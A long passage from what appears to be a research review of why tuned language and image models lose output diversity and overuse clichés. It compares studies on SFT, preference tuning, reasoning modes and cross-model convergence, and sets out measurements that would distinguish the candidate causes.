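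Those percentages represent none, three and eight questions out of 200, and a question counts only if all ten answers fall into the same group. The average number of groups per question is a steadier measure. It fell from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and to 8.01 at DPO, so by this measure both stages contributed about equally. Liu's better evidence is the average entropy of the next-token predictions, which fell from 1.18 to 1.06 at SFT and then to 0.78 at DPO.

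Most of the disagreement comes from how the papers measure similarity. If ten answers all say, in different words, that watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, Fortier and colleagues' method scores them as nearly identical, while Liu's may put them in several groups. In one of Liu's own checks, all ten answers from a Qwen model fell into a single group on 40% of questions when judged by spelling and on 79% when judged by embeddings. In another, raising the limit on answer length from 40 tokens to 200 cut the share measured by spelling from 32% to 8%.

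Fortier and colleagues left the base model out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the high similarity after SFT came from SFT. Ten good answers to the same question also share a subject, which raises their similarity even when their content differs. Parikh cites a reanalysis of earlier work on the same kind of requests, which found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the threshold for being alike.

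The 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 appears in all three studies. Parikh's entropies appear in the table as effective numbers of answers.

| Measure for Tulu 3 8B | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues: similarity (higher is narrower) | not tested | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Liu: groups among ten answers | 9.5 | 9.0 | not tested | 9.3 |
| Parikh: effective number of one-word answers | 15 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

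For this model, each side's figures fit the other side's conclusion better, because Fortier and colleagues recorded considerable further narrowing at DPO, while Liu found a loss at SFT that later training mostly reversed. Liu attributes the difference between Tulu and Zephyr to their training recipes, which is consistent with the contrast between the Think and Instruct routes. There is no good reason to expect the same stage to be responsible in every model. SFT usually causes a large loss of variety in meaning, and DPO can remove a further amount, from almost nothing to about a quarter of the base model's variety.

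### The claim that RLHF adds nothing

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) is more relevant to sentence-level clichés because it measures named features of style. Mahapatra counted 24 of them, including headings, numbered lists, semicolons and "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each model, and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large collection of training text. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as it appears in the collection. Mahapatra claims that RLHF does not make departures from 1 worse, because none of four base models differed significantly from its instruction-tuned version.

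| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The test could not detect a thirteenfold increase, so it is too weak to show that nothing changed. The averages are very noisy because a few features dominate them. The tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,097 times as often as the comparison text, and that one feature contributes roughly 87 of the model's average of 104.6. With numbers this uneven, 24 features are too few to establish a difference or rule one out.

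The pairs can't isolate the effect of RLHF either, because each tuned version also went through SFT and Mahapatra tested no checkpoint in between. According to the paper, only the two Llama models had RLHF. The average nearly tripled for one of them and fell slightly for the other. Juzek and Ward compared a better-matched pair, a base Llama model and its tuned version, and found large differences in vocabulary.

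Mahapatra's explanation for the departures is more persuasive than the claim about RLHF. Training text contains every kind of document, but people mostly ask chatbots to explain things, and explanations have more headings and lists than novels do. Suppose 5% of the training text is how-to guides with 10 headings per 1,000 words, and the rest has 0.1 per 1,000. The overall rate is about 0.6, so a model that wrote only guides, with as many headings as people put in them, would use headings nearly 17 times as often as its training text does. This shift in context could account for many headings and numbered lists, but it cannot explain why a model uses a phrase more often than people writing the same kind of text.

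One base-model result is also hard to interpret. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the comparison text. Meta has not released Llama's training data, so Mahapatra used a sample from the Pile, a public collection that predates ChatGPT, as the comparison. Llama 3.1 appeared in 2024, so its base model may have learnt the phrase from web pages written by chatbots.

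### Preferences already in the base model

Parikh tested base models without relying on them to answer properly. For each category, the study took the most common answers among the 105 models, usually about six, and compared the probabilities each base model assigned to them. The base models gave the overall favourite the highest probability in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% for a random choice among six. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the favourite's share of the probability among those answers from 44% to 58%.

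Parikh found that the favourites usually aren't the most common words. The favourite was the models' most frequent answer, as measured by word frequency in general text, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as frequent as "carrot", yet the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only 4 times out of 828. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that the models chose freely. If models had picked among the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have averaged a 12% share instead of 63%.

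Frequency still has some influence, as more frequent words tended to get more answers within a category. The test also used each word's frequency across all kinds of text, whereas a base model learns how often a word follows a particular context. "Carrot" could be the usual example in lists of vegetables even though people write about potatoes more. The result therefore rules out raw word frequency as the explanation, but not the pretraining data.

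Experiments with random choices show how SFT can settle on one of a base model's existing preferences. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 for random choices such as a digit, a die roll or a prime number under 50. They began each of the 15 tasks with 100 different openings, such as "drum roll... your lucky number is:" and "According to my calculations, the number is". The base models' favourite numbers depended on the opening. For example, a base model preferred 7 after one opening and 1 after another.

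After SFT, all 100 openings led to nearly the same probabilities, which closely matched those that one particular opening had produced in the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning then made the most likely numbers even more likely. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid that crystallises around a seed and then settles.

The evidence for the seed is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. The researchers picked the seed by searching the 100 base-model distributions for the one closest to the results after SFT, and the closest of a hundred will often look like a good match. They couldn't find a seed for more open tasks, such as naming a colour or writing a metaphor about time, and numbers from 1 to 500 didn't follow the later part of the pattern. Their results do show convincingly that SFT removes the base model's sensitivity to the phrasing of a request. Rewording a prompt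 is therefore less likely to get a different answer from a tuned model.

Fortier and colleagues came closer to showing cause and effect by changing the SFT data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors unrelated to the five subjects they would test. The model still favoured particular images, usually describing time as a river and nostalgia as a photograph.

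Next, they added one metaphor for each test subject to the training data. A single example comparing time to a river raised the share of river metaphors from 57% to 90%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich produced no sandwich metaphors, even though the model went through the data more than a dozen times. The model learned to use the sandwich metaphor only when the data included five to seven copies of it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining but has difficulty introducing new ones.

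This counts against the simplest overfitting explanation, in which a model memorises whatever its demonstrations contain. Apparently a handful of demonstrations can strengthen a habit that is already likely, while an unlikely one needs much more repetition. But real SFT sets contain millions of examples, and a phrase that occurs in thousands of them is repeated enough even if it was unlikely at first.

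Adding the food metaphors to the SFT data lowered the share of the most common image for all five subjects. Rivers fell from 57% to 39%, and photographs as an image of nostalgia fell from 79% to 32%. The model did not use the sandwich metaphor, but its output still became less predictable. These results count against the researchers' suggestion that more varied SFT data may not cure the sameness.

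Fortier and colleagues looked for the same preferences in untuned base models by giving them the start of a sentence to complete. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, the completions ranged from rubber bands to worms. Adding an assistant-style opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", was enough to produce most of the collapse. Llama's base model then chose a river 87% of the time, while the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

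That result fits the idea that tuning reveals existing preferences, but it doesn't show where they came from. The models are recent enough for their pretraining data to include chatbot conversations, so a base model given "Sure! Happy to help." may be imitating an earlier chatbot. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 was trained on more text of this kind. If the base models are imitating earlier chatbots, the preference arose when older models were tuned and reached the new ones through the web. A base model trained only on text from before 2022 would be a better test.

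SFT also changed which clichés were most common. With the assistant-like opening, Llama's base model most often called nostalgia a time machine, language a bridge and hope a light. After the researchers' SFT, it most often called them a photograph, a map and a compass, respectively. Only the river for time and the shadow for doubt stayed the same. Pretraining seems to supply several stock images for each subject, and the tuning data helps determine which becomes most common.

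### The arrival of "serendipity"

At least one cliché appeared so abruptly after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that it is doubtful SFT merely revealed a habit the base model already had. Parikh asked each version of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word 200 times. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 usable answers. After SFT, the word was the most common choice, with 27 of 198 answers (14%). Its share dropped to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

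The base model chose "serendipity" zero times out of 199, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Even at that rate, SFT would have made the word at least nine times as common. Two smaller models, OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3, never chose it in 50 attempts at any stage.

Parikh searched the SFT data and found "serendipity" in 395 of 2.15 million examples, or about one in 5,400. Some of these examples show the model how to use software tools, including an imaginary random-word generator. The generator returned "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. Another AI model had written the generator's output, so the examples may have passed on that model's bias towards the word.

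The sequence fits an explanation based on SFT data much better than one based on preference tuning, which in this case made the cliché rarer. The SFT explanation resembles OpenAI's account of how a model's habit of mentioning goblins could pass to the next model through outputs reused as training data. But finding a word in the SFT data doesn't prove that the examples containing it caused the habit, especially when there are so few of them. To test this, Parikh proposes fine-tuning the same base model with and without the examples that contain "serendipity".

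## Whether newer models are more rigid than older ones

People who call newer models more rigid may mean that one model's answers to the same prompt vary less, that different companies' models have grown more alike, or that clichés have become more common. These can change independently. For example, a model can repeat itself and still differ from other models. When Parikh asked Claude Fable 5 to name a cheese, it answered "gouda" in all eight runs, while the usual answer among other models was "cheddar".

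### Variation in one model's answers

Comparing releases directly requires giving successive models the same prompts many times. Few researchers have done this, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *SlopBench* (2026), by Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh of the company Slashy, tested 18 recent models on 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each. It measured how often a model's answers to the same task began with the same five words. Converted to percentages, the average was 92% for Mistral Large and 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

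The study was not designed to compare releases, but it includes more than one version from three developers. GPT-5.4 Mini used its most common opening in 61% of its answers, compared with 72–75% for the three GPT-5.6 models. The share was 51% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 62–69% for three later Claude models, and it was 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The later models repeated themselves more in every case. However, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small versions, so size could account for two of the gaps, and the Gemini gap is slight. Some repetition is also appropriate, since an email to Carol should usually begin by greeting her. Removing greetings and headings lowered every model's score a little and barely changed the ranking.

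DeepSeek's models, by contrast, became less rigid. In Parikh's test of 96 categories, DeepSeek V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 categories, while the later V3.2 did so in 7. Both models come from the same base model, but V3.2 had further training with a new reinforcement learning recipe. Parikh therefore attributes the difference to training after the base model.

### Resemblance between companies' models

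In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used 100 open-ended requests from real users and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which the subject suggests original uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. They grouped the models into nine release periods and measured the distance between the embeddings of answers by different developers' models within each period.

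On the uses task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the ordinary requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random to represent each developer in each period. The trend was downward every time, so its direction doesn't depend on a few unusual models. But the uses task has only ten objects, and the fall on ordinary requests is small.

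The result is hard to interpret because it rests on one answer per prompt from each model. If two identical models choose evenly among the same ten answers, they will agree only 10% of the time. If both later narrow their choice to the same two answers, they will agree 50% of the time, but only because each model varies less. Distinguishing reduced variation within each model from greater similarity between models requires several answers per prompt from each model.

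Layout also affects embeddings. In a pilot test, Parikh found that Ernie 4.5 ranked as the most unusual model on an embedding measure because its answers were long and heavily formatted. When limited to one-word answers, it was more conventional than most models. Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text, so a layout shared by newer models could explain some of the convergence.

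Parikh's one-word answers avoid that problem. Parikh compared releases across 58 models from six developers using surprisal, which is lower when a model's answers are common among other models. Within each developer's line, later releases tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal (−1 would mean that every release was more conventional than the one before). But this comparison mixes large and small models. When Parikh compared large models only with large ones and small with small, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.42).

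That weak average hides a steady decline in four of the six lines. The table gives scores in bits.

| Line | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 |
| Qwen | 2.5-72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3 models: 1.20–1.57 |

The fall of 0.82 bits in the GPT line means the later model's answers were, on average, about 1.8 times as common among other models as the earlier model's. The measure also fell in all four lines when Parikh compared models of similar size.

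Claude's scores also fell at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 105 models. They then rose to 1.67 for Opus 5, 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, but stayed between 1.19 and 1.35 for Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. DeepSeek rose from 1.61 for V3-0324 to 3.23 for V3.2, then fell to 1.81 for V4 Pro. Without Claude, the correlation for models of similar size would be −0.40 (*p* = 0.014), but Parikh points out that the choice to exclude Claude was made after the data had been seen.

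Most of the models in the comparison are recent, which could by itself make older models seem unusual. Parikh checked this by scoring every model against groups with equal numbers of models from three periods, and the ranking hardly changed. The growing conformity of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen on these questions is therefore probably real, but it doesn't hold across the whole industry.

### Grammar and vocabulary

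*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compares opening paragraphs that two generations of models wrote for *New York Times* articles. Each model received a headline and the first three words of the real paragraph. The older models were base models from 2023, including LLaMA and Falcon, and the newer ones were tuned models such as Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. The researchers analysed the sentences with a detailed computer grammar of English, then calculated the entropy of the constructions and of the word types. Word types here are grammatical categories, such as verbs that introduce reported speech, not distinct words.

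The newer models used a narrower range of constructions than the older ones and a much narrower range of word types. The newspaper's paragraphs hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 35–39% of the older models' sentences and about a third of the journalists', but only 1–4% of the newer models'. The newer models also varied their punctuation less and mentioned fewer names, dates and measurements. Gude and colleagues suspect that training to reduce factual errors made the models avoid specifics.

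All the older models were base models and all the newer ones had been tuned, so the comparison can't separate the effect of generation from the effect of tuning. The prompts also differed. The base models continued a text, while the newer ones were told to write a paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences, which may have discouraged short sentences. In the best-matched pair, two Mistral models with 7 billion parameters each, short sentences made up 38% of the base model's output and 4% of the tuned model's, a difference that size can't explain.

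Two other studies seem to contradict the idea that newer models write less varied text. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compared essays collected from six models in 2024 with essays that six models wrote from the same prompts in 2026. The 2026 group used more distinct words, but largely because it wrote more. In essays on health misinformation, GPT-3.5 produced about 300,000 words and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1.26 million from roughly the same number of requests. Longer texts contain more distinct words but also repeat common words more, so the older models, which wrote less, had a higher ratio of distinct words to total words. Because both measures depend on length, neither ranking is much evidence of how rich a model's vocabulary is.

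Roongta and colleagues used a measure that depends less on length, roughly the number of words a text runs before repetition passes a set level. All 18 models scored higher than the human texts in all four kinds of writing tested. For emails, where the human and model texts were most similar in length, the models scored between 107 and 150, and the human texts scored 101.5. But the human emails came from employees of the energy company Enron, and the other human texts were tweets, blog posts and chat messages. Everyday writing like this is probably plainer than the polished prose models tend to produce.

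The result is evidence against the claim that AI prose always has a poor vocabulary, but it compares models with people, so it can't show a trend between releases. A model with a varied vocabulary can also still repeat itself in other ways. Mistral Large scored about average on this measure, but its openings were by far the most repetitive.

### Old clichés fade and new ones appear

The features that mark a model's style can change within two years. Rudnicka and Juzek compared how often models used common words in the essays on health misinformation. The main pattern in those frequencies separated the 2024 and 2026 groups almost completely. The one exception, Mistral Nemo, was in the 2026 group but came out in mid-2024. "Not", "but" and "than" were among the words most typical of the newer style, which fits the complaints about contrast frames.

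Individual models also moved in different directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 used contractions such as "don't" about 30,600 times per million words, compared with 2,600 for an earlier Claude Haiku. GPT-5.4 Mini, from the same 2026 group, used them about 1,200 times per million.

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing firm Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, although many readers treat the em dash as a sign of AI writing. It also used other well-known signs, such as "delve", 29% less often than people as a group. But it used corrective phrases like "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often. Claude Opus 5 had its own form of contrast, "less like a … and more like", which was about 105 times as common as in the human articles, partly because people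 rarely use the phrase.

Lists of well-known signs favour newer models because they contain words like "delve", which became notorious when older models overused them. A newer model can do well on such a list even if it has acquired just as many new habits. Druck also searched each model's articles, without using a list, for words and phrases that were more common than in the human articles. Astra had about 3,700 of these, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all those found in either model, only 45% were found in both. By another measure, Claude Opus 5's word frequencies were closer to people's than Claude Opus 4's were, while Astra's were further away than GPT-4.1's. Graphite sells marketing services and benefits from the attention such findings attract, but it has released the articles and its counts for others to check.

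Whether something counts as a cliché can depend on which human text is used for comparison. Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as the human writers in Graphite's sample of articles. SlopBench's human emails, tweets, blogs and chat messages contained almost no em dashes, so even the lowest rate for any model in any kind of writing was 12 times the highest human rate. Graphite's comparison is fairer for judging articles.

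This turnover is hard to explain by anything that stays fixed between releases. If the token vocabulary or the basic design of the network caused a particular phrase, the phrase should last as long as that part of the system. OpenAI's goblins affected only the versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, according to Druck, and "in addition" was 14 times as common in GPT-5.6 Sol's articles as in Astra's. OpenAI keeps its models' design private, so outsiders can't rule out a relevant change between releases. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 are a cleaner case because they share a base model but differ greatly in how varied and how conventional their answers are.

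A fixed design could still explain why models always have some clichés. If the design tends to concentrate probability on a few continuations, every model will overuse some of them, and training will determine which ones. Suppressing em dashes might then lead a model to overuse something else, as happened with Mozo Quesada and colleagues' banned names.

Fixed design explains contrast frames better than it explains em dashes, because contrast frames persist in recent models from more than one developer. But the wording differs: Astra uses "rather than", while Claude uses "less X, more Y". A lasting reward for answers that sound careful would more easily explain why different phrases serve the same purpose than a quirk of particular tokens would.

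### Image generators

Image generators became less varied between 2022 and 2024, according to two studies from 2024. Pietro Astolfi and colleagues reported that newer models made more realistic pictures and followed prompts more closely than earlier ones, but covered less of the world's variety. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues measured variety in particular attributes, such as the shape of a cookie. They wrote six prompts for each of 100 everyday subjects without specifying these attributes, generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of 12 models, and used GPT-4o to answer questions about the pictures.

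Each score is the entropy of the answers divided by the highest possible entropy, so it runs from 0 to 1. For an attribute with two values, such as whether an umbrella is open or closed, a score of 0.64 means a split of about 84% to 16%, and 0.47 means a split of 90% to 10%. The table gives average scores for six of the models, first for pictures made from a single prompt and then for pictures from all six prompts pooled.

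| Model | Single prompt | Six prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| SDXL | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.32 | 0.47 |

FLUX.1-dev scored only 0.22 for "a princess at a children's party" and consistently drew a white princess with a dress and tiara. Labelling errors probably don't explain the trend, though they could make an older model with unclear pictures look varied. In a test on the shapes of cakes, GPT-4o agreed with human raters on 88% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 91% of FLUX.1-dev's. Sampler settings are harder to rule out, since Rassin and colleagues ran each model at its own defaults.

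Models that followed prompts more closely produced less varied pictures. Variety had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of pictures that gave no usable answer, usually because the requested object was missing. The researchers excluded those pictures from the scores, so they did not add to the variety directly.

Captions in the training data may be one reason for the link. People seldom write "yellow banana", so pictures captioned "banana" mostly show yellow ones, and a model that follows captions closely learns to draw yellow bananas by default. Images from three early Stable Diffusion models were about as varied as the training pictures with captions of this kind. The captions may explain those models' defaults, but the later decline in variety needs a further cause or a change in the data.

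Larger models were also less varied, with a rank correlation of −0.84. But the three models in the DeepFloyd family scored 0.64, 0.62 and 0.61 from smallest to largest, so size alone may matter little. The gap between SDXL and its distilled, few-step version, SDXL-Turbo, was larger, which agrees with the evidence that distillation makes pictures more alike.

A later study by Google DeepMind ranked newer models as more varied. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues showed people two sets of eight pictures, each from a different model. The raters counted how many values of a named attribute, such as the colour of apples, they saw in each set, and then chose the more diverse set. The researchers collected 24,591 judgements. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best among the five models, while the older Imagen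 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not significantly beat any rival. Google made three of the five models, including Imagen 3.

In a trial with sets of eight pictures whose variety the researchers already knew, raters judged correctly only 27% of the time without a named attribute, and 78% of the time when they knew the attribute and counted before judging. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore criticise earlier work, including the study by Astolfi and colleagues, for using prompts that neither require nor control variation.

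The same criticism doesn't apply to GRADE, which also names its attributes. The two studies have no model in common, so both could be right. Variety may have fallen between the early Stable Diffusion models and FLUX.1, then recovered in some commercial models. A commercial service may also add details to a short prompt before generating the picture, which would make the results more varied than those from the image model alone.

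### Possible causes of a trend

Some of the change in text models may come from reasoning, which many recent models write out by default. Parikh tested 25 models that let users switch reasoning off. Their average surprisal was 1.54 bits at the default setting and 2.10 with reasoning off, and 22 of the 25 were more conventional at the default. This 0.56-bit difference is about two-thirds of the drop from GPT-3.5, which had no reasoning mode, to GPT-6.1 Sol. Comparisons between releases would be fairer with reasoning switched off wherever possible.

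Karouzos and colleagues found that removing the reasoning from OLMo's Think models hardly made their answers more varied. But they measured how much one model's answers differ from each other, while Parikh measured how common the answers are among other models. Reasoning could lead a model to replace its own most common answer with the one most common among other models, without changing how much its answers vary.

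Heavier tuning is an explanation with stronger experimental support, because comparisons of training stages show that tuning can greatly reduce variety. Parikh's panel fits this explanation, since models tuned by hobbyists or given a persona averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading American developers. But the amount of tuning can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2 had more training than V3-0324 and was more varied. The content of the training data and the rewards probably matters too.

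The effects of size and tuning are hard to separate in text models. Parikh cites a benchmark in which larger models often gave less varied output than smaller ones from the same family, but notes that the newest models tested also tend to be larger and more heavily tuned.

Training on text written by other models could make different companies' models more alike. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't account for hidden links of this kind. OLMo's tuning data includes AI-written tool outputs that favour "serendipity", which shows how a habit might pass from one model to another. Even so, Druck found that 65% of the overused words and phrases were specific to one developer's models.

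Parikh found that related models resemble each other even in their rare answers. Of 93 models with a relative in the panel, 56 were closest to a relative in their choice of less common answers. If models shared only a general tendency to choose common or rare answers, the expected number would be about 43. Recycled text has evidently not erased the differences between model families.

It may have taught models a similar order of preference, though. When they name a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers are mustard. But people often mention ketchup and mustard together, so models could have learnt this from human writing just as easily.

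Readers may also notice clichés more because they see more text written by models. Druck cites figures showing that about half of American employees now use AI at work at least occasionally, up from a fifth two years earlier. If a phrase appears in 5% of a chatbot's answers, someone who reads four answers a month will see it about once every five months, while someone who reads 20 a day will see it about once a day. Complaints could therefore increase even if newer models used the phrase no more often than older ones.

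## Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

Nearly every explanation predicts that a tuned model will repeat itself, so repetition alone doesn't show the cause. Their predictions for other measurements differ more. The table treats mode collapse and rewards for a style separately, although both can arise from preference tuning.

| Measurement | Overfitting | Mode collapse from preference tuning | Reward for a style | Lower-level cause |
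|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out loss, by epoch | Training loss keeps falling while held-out loss rises | No gap needed | No gap needed | No gap needed |
| Search for near-copies in the training data | Some, if the model memorised particular examples | None | None | None |
| Cliché rate and output diversity at every checkpoint | Rate rises and diversity falls with repeated passes over the data | Diversity falls at preference tuning, and common answers gain most | Rate rises at preference tuning, though diversity may not change | Tokens: habit present in the base model. Template or sampler: depends on the settings used |
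| Base model's ranking of the cliché | High or low | Usually high | High or low | High for tokens and sampler |
| Retraining with one reward term removed | No change | Little change | Rate falls sharply | No change |
| Retraining with a larger β | No change | Diversity recovers | Rate falls | No change |
| Changing only the template, temperature, guidance or noise schedule | Little change | Small recovery at most | Little change | Rate changes sharply |

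The loss in the first row is the loss on held-out demonstrations for SFT and on held-out comparisons for preference tuning. Neither loss shows whether the demonstrations were narrow, so anyone with access to the tuning data should also count how often the cliché appears there.

Searching for copied text works best on long passages. Karouzos and colleagues looked for runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens that OLMo's tuning data shared with their 15 test tasks. Nine tasks overlapped by 2% or less and the other six by 7% to 30%. The same search on a model's output would find memorised sentences, but a name or a four-word phrase is too short to trace to any one document. Finding no copies rules out recitation but not other kinds of overfitting.

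The prediction about β is the least reliable in the table, since Kirk and colleagues found the opposite.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer notices that its assistant overuses the "not X but Y" construction in essays. People writing similar essays use it 0.3 times per 1,000 words. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measurement | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
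| Uses of the frame per 1,000 words | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | 2.30 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Effective number of different arguments | 30 | 21 | 20 |

The frame becomes six times as common during preference tuning, while held-out loss and diversity barely change. It was still rare after the model had learnt the demonstrations, so overfitting to them is an unlikely cause. The model might instead have overfitted the comparisons used in preference tuning. But if it picks the preferred answer in 72% of the comparisons it trained on and 70% of new ones, the gap is too small to suggest much overfitting there either.

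Mode collapse also fits badly. If sentences average 20 words, the frame appeared in 0.8% of them before preference tuning and 4.8% afterwards. A cause of mode collapse such as typicality bias would normally make such a rare pattern rarer. Instead, the choice between using the frame and leaving it out became more varied, with its effective number of outputs rising from 1.05 to 1.21.

The checkpoints share a token vocabulary, and the developer sampled the last two with the same template and settings, so none of these can explain the rise between those two. The template might still trigger a habit learnt in tuning, but a rate of 2.2 without the template would rule that out too.

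A reward for style remains a possible explanation, and its size can be checked. If each use of the contrast frame adds the same amount Δ*r* to an answer's reward, and uses occur independently, the ideal tuned model multiplies the rate by exp(Δ*r*/β). At β = 0.1, a sixfold rise requires Δ*r* = 0.18, so each extra use raises an answer's odds of being preferred by 20%. That is slightly less than the effect Zamaraeva and colleagues found for "rather than" in human ratings, so a reward of this size is plausible.

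But the reward could favor the contrast frame for several reasons. Raters may like the frame itself, or they may like careful-sounding answers, which use it more often. The preferred answers may also come mostly from another model that overuses the frame. The developer could repeat preference tuning without the comparisons in which one answer uses the frame more often than the other. If the rate drops to 0.4, those comparisons taught the habit. If it stays near 2.4, the model is probably picking up the frame along with some other trait. To test for another model's influence, the developer would need comparisons in which the same model wrote both answers.

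### Similarity without a fair baseline

Real measurements of diversity are harder to interpret than the invented ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. The study measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings on the same scale Fortier and colleagues later used. A single model's repeated answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

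Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. To get a fairer baseline, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 43 of the original study's models. It paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering method did. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

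Part of the effect remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The current version of their paper describes the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale.

The re-examination also changed the interpretation of the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted answers to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. Such a plot reduces each embedding to two numbers. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the same kind of plot for 12 topics, it kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. They then had a language model label the metaphors in the original study's answers. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, less often than thieves. The answers therefore had one dominant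 cliché and many rare alternatives, which is stronger evidence of a cliché than two groups would have been. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so metaphors are generally less uniform than in this example.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be copying a human habit at close to the human rate. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most were machine-written. Parikh's records avoid this problem because they come from American students around 2004. When each model got one vote, so that its own repetition didn't count, the top answer received an average of 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The gap would probably have been wider with a broader sample of people, since students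 are a narrow group.

Embeddings can also overstate variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how widely the embeddings spread rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference small enough to be chance. The idea counts are also uncertain because the labelling model couldn't classify many of the new metaphors. Vocabulary is no more reliable, since the model with the most repetitive openings in SlopBench used varied words.

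Failed remedies should be interpreted with the same caution. Jiang and colleagues' 61% came from a test of min-p, a sampler that discards unlikely tokens using a cutoff that depends on the model's confidence. They interpreted the remaining similarity as a sign of collapse even with a sampler designed for variety. But a reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's developers collected found no gain in diversity over ordinary samplers. If min-p doesn't increase variety in general, its failure here is weak evidence about whether sampling causes the similarity.

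### Comparing answers of equal quality

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, studied programs written by language models, because running a program shows whether it works and what it does. This let them separate useful variety from useless output. They wrote 108 tasks that described the input but set no goal, so many different programs were acceptable, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if their results matched on all the test inputs, however different the code looked.

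Preference-tuned models produced less varied outputs than SFT-only models on measures that ignored validity. They scored higher on variety when the researchers counted only differences involving working programs, but their valid programs, considered alone, were more repetitive.

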